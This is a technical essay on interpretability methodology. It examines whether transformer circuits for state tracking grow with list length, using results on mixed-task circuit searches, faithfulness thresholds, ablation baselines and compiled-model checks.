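Whether the circuit appears to grow can depend on whether it must be complete. Suppose a model can follow 8 updates either by a scan or by a smaller shortcut that fails on longer lists, and it runs both. A search for a faithful circuit may return the shortcut at 8 updates and the scan at 64, in which case the circuit grows. A complete circuit for 8 updates includes both the shortcut and the rounds of the scan that can replace it. If the shortcut has more components than the additional rounds needed for 64 updates, the complete circuit is smaller at 64 updates than at 8.

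Any test that removes components also needs a comparison with random removals, since damage alone may not show much about a particular component. In Gao and Gao's experiments, removing 20 heads that retrieve the matching labels lowered the preference for the correct answer by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers hardly changed it. But removing six of the heads that store information at the labels did no more damage than removing six random ones.

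### Circuits found on mixed inputs

Mixed lengths also affect which circuit a search finds. Averaging edge scores over lengths can hide a decisive edge, just as averaging them over positions can. In an invented example, one edge has an effect of 1 on lists of 40 swaps and none on lists of 4, while another has an effect of 0.2 on all lists. If a tenth of the lists are long, the first edge averages 0.1 and ranks below the second, so the search may drop it. If half are long, it averages 0.5 and ranks above the second.

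If the mix includes enough long lists, the search can lead to the opposite mistake. If the model uses 20 heads for short lists and a different 20 for long ones, a circuit that works for both has 40 heads, twice as many as either length needs. Someone who compared it with a circuit found using only short lists would wrongly conclude that longer lists require twice as many heads.

Rai and colleagues tested this kind of mixing with tasks instead of lengths. They searched for circuits on 600 prompts about one task, on 600 about another, and on an equal mixture, and then tested each circuit on both tasks separately. Every circuit had the same size, 5% of the model's edges. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding two numbers and remembering which of two boxes holds an object gave these scores:

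| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are useless for each other's task, but the third works for both. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the other circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the third circuit and its scores couldn't tell that it combines two mechanisms.

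The result also indicates that the single-task circuits are far from minimal. The mixed circuit has as many edges as the addition circuit and shares only 43% of them, but it is equally faithful on addition. Some of the edges from the boxes circuit may contribute to addition, but the simplest explanation is that more than half of the addition circuit was unnecessary. A circuit with a fixed number of edges can therefore include a second mechanism without losing accuracy.

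Circuit searches differ in how common a task must be before they include it. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed the indirect-object task with the task of completing repeated sequences. A circuit found using only repeated sequences did worse on indirect objects than the fully ablated model. When indirect-object prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the circuit recovered 88% of a dedicated circuit's score, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores on both tasks stayed close to those of their dedicated circuits across most mixtures.

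The outcome also depended on the scoring method. With a cruder estimate of each edge's effect, the mixture of addition and boxes gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes. Rai and colleagues conclude that a mixture can produce a circuit that combines mechanisms but doesn't always do so, and they warn that a search may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. That warning applies to long lists, which are rare in many datasets. But short and long lists presumably share more of the model than two unrelated tasks do, so mixing them may have milder effects.

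Combining circuits found separately is no safer. When Mondorf and colleagues joined their circuits for repeating and reversing a string, accuracy on reversing fell from 96% to 10%, although the joined circuit still contained every neuron of the reversing circuit. Part of the drop may come from the ablation, which used average activations from the repeating task. The joined circuit also scored 78% on repeating only the last item, which neither circuit could do alone. A circuit for all lengths therefore isn't necessarily the sum of the circuits for each length, and adding the parts for 40 swaps could reduce accuracy on 4 swaps.

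### Short lists, long lists and where the answer stands

Rai and colleagues also tested circuits on other versions of the same task. Some versions of the boxes task differ in the number of objects, each in its own box. A test of different update counts would need a table of the same form, but nothing moves in these prompts, and each circuit again has 5% of the edges.

| Circuit found on | Qwen2.5-7B: 2 objects | 5 objects | 8 objects | Llama-3.1-8B: 2 objects | 5 objects | 8 objects |
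|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 objects | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 5 objects | 1.42 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 8 objects | 1.98 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The Qwen2.5-7B columns don't establish that the circuits are nested. The circuit found on 2 objects loses much of its faithfulness on longer lists, while the circuit found on 8 objects recovers at least the full effect at every length. But on 2 objects, the 8-object circuit has almost twice the model's own effect, so it isn't faithful there. It still passes Rai and colleagues' test because they count a transfer as failed only if the circuit scores lower than the one found on the target version.

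The Llama-3.1-8B columns don't fit the nested pattern well either. Its circuit from 2 objects does worse on 2 objects than on 8, so longer lists don't explain its failures. Short lists are harder for Qwen2.5-7B, which answers 67.8% of prompts with 2 objects correctly, compared with 98.2% of those with 5.

Another set of prompts always lists eight objects and changes only which one the question asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about the first seven objects and 0.27 on the eighth, for a mean of 0.70. The eighth object's own circuit scores 0.93 on the eighth. The circuit for the fourth object has a mean of 0.98, but it scores 1.35 on the first object and 0.63 on the last. So in a real model too, an average close to 1 can come from scores that are too high for some objects and too low for others.

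These prompts all have the same number of objects, so the position of the relevant information alone can change the circuit. For state tracking, the decisive swaps should therefore be spread in the same way over lists of 4 and 40 swaps. Otherwise, a difference between the circuits may come from where those swaps are.

Across all tasks and models, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other version, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. A circuit counted as failing only if its shortfall exceeded what resampling the test prompts could produce. This accounts for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the search for circuits. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same data had only 58% of their combined edges in common.

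Only one comparison adds an update, the one between sums of two and three numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuits for the two lengths both scored 0.93 on two numbers and 0.90 on three, so each did as well on the other length as that length's own circuit. Their overlap was only 0.36, so fairly different sets of edges can perform equally well. This is evidence that each number of updates does not need its own circuit.

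The evidence is weak, though, because the circuit found on the longer sums did better in two other comparisons in the paper. With the cruder scoring method, the circuit found on two-number sums scored 0.83 on three-number sums, while the circuit found on three-number sums scored 0.91. When the researchers grouped the prompts automatically before finding the circuits, the circuit from the three-number group worked on both kinds of sum, but the one from the two-number group worked only on its own kind. Three updates are also too few to distinguish a scan from other mechanisms that need a slightly larger circuit for a longer list.

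### Testing each length separately

The direct test for modular addition works for any kind of update, but its outcome may depend on the faithfulness threshold used to find the smallest circuit at each number of updates n. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuits for the indirect-object task in two versions of a model, one trained on inputs designed to mislead it. Both versions need about the same number of edges to reach 85% faithfulness. Above 85%, the faithfulness of the ordinary version's circuit improves only slowly as edges are added, and that version needs the larger circuit at 90% and 95%.

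The same could happen with 4 and 40 swaps, so the researcher should plot faithfulness against circuit size for every n instead of reporting one size. A rise in circuit size that appears at faithfulness thresholds of 85%, 90% and 95% is much better evidence of growth than one that appears at a single threshold.

The next step is to run each circuit at every other n. In this invented result, each circuit is the smallest one found that reaches 0.95 on its own lists:

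| Circuit found at | Components | 4 updates | 8 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 updates | 10 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8 updates | 14 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 16 updates | 18 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

This is roughly the nested pattern that a scan would produce. If the sizes grew but the circuit from 4 updates scored 0.95 at all three lengths, the searches on longer lists would have returned unnecessary parts. An average of those scores couldn't distinguish these cases.

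As in the boxes task, a low score on longer lists may mean that the same heads carry a weaker signal. Gao and Gao found one way this can happen. Using prompts with 12 labelled examples, they fitted a formula for how much attention each head gives to the matching labels. On prompts with 18 examples, the formula overestimated this attention for more than 90% of heads. Each head had a nearly fixed amount of attention for the matching labels, so adding examples divided that amount among more labels.

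The researcher could keep the number of tokens constant by padding the shorter lists with filler sentences, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, or with identity updates, such as adding 0 or swapping a slot with itself. The training data for Li and colleagues' models already includes the identity, since it is one of the possible rearrangements, but probably not long runs of it.

The size of the circuit can depend on where the padding is, even when the numbers of real updates and tokens stay the same. Suppose a model runs an ideal scan on a list of 64 tokens, with 8 real updates and 56 identity updates as padding. If the real updates come last, the first three rounds combine them, and a circuit can omit the other three. If they come first, the model needs all six rounds to bring their product to the end of the list, so the circuit must be larger.

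Running the test with the real updates at the end, and again with them at the start, would help separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the distance they span. If the model uses a scan, its circuit should grow as the number of real updates rises from 8 to 64 when they come at the end, but should need all six rounds at every number when they come at the start. Growth in both versions would suggest that the model needs more components for the updates themselves. The averages used for ablation would have to match the layout as well as the length.

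The full model must also be able to do the task at each n. Haklay and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model's prediction was valid, which avoids explaining wrong answers. On long lists, however, this filter can keep lucky guesses. A model that guesses the state of a light switch is right half the time, so half of its prompts would pass. It's therefore better to first exclude any length at which accuracy on all prompts is low, then filter the remaining prompts. The long lists that remain should also be no easier than the discarded ones. They could be easier if, for instance, their last few swaps happened to determine the answer.

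Each score needs a random baseline at the same number of updates, n. The obvious choice is a set of random circuits with the same number of components in each layer as the circuit being tested. If random circuits of 30 heads score 0.6 on 4 updates and 0 on 40, part of the tested circuit's apparent success on short lists doesn't depend on which heads it contains.

An untrained model is a useful second baseline. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences generated by a process with four hidden states, grouped their activations into four clusters, and compared the transitions between clusters with the true transitions between states. When the tokens gave clear evidence of the state, the average error was 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels and 0.120 for an untrained transformer. Most of the structure was therefore available without training,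 but a comparison with shuffled labels alone would have suggested that training produced it. Training did make a difference when the tokens were less informative, with an error of 0.221 for the trained model and 0.271 for the untrained one. All the sequences had 40 tokens, so the experiment doesn't address length, but a circuit search could also mistake structure available without training for learned structure.

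The researcher would also have to choose which values of n to compare, and the scores for individual prompts could help. Rai and colleagues record which edges matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar edges and then search for a circuit in each group. Applied to lists of 2 to 16 updates, this method might put the boundaries between groups after 2, 4 and 8 updates, as expected for an ideal scan, or elsewhere. The groups are only a starting point. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, even though the circuits for the two kinds of sum worked equally well on both in the main comparison. It also tended to divide small datasets too finely when the number of groups was not set in advance.

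Korznikov and colleagues find a separate circuit for each prompt. In their model trained on children's stories, 14 of 15 additional prompts had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that reached a faithfulness of 0.95. Doing this for lists of swaps would give a range of circuit sizes for each number of swaps, instead of a single size, so a few unusual prompts couldn't determine the result. The circuit for one prompt may omit parts that other prompts with the same number of swaps require, so the circuits would also have to work on new prompts of that length.

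Before applying the test to a trained model, a researcher could check it on one whose circuits are known. Mondorf and colleagues checked their search this way by compiling four simple string programs directly into transformer weights. The search recovered every neuron the programs used. A compiled scan with one head and one MLP per round should give 6 components for 8 updates and 12 for 64. If the search returned 12 for both, or 6 and 40, its results on a trained model would not be reliable evidence for or against growth.
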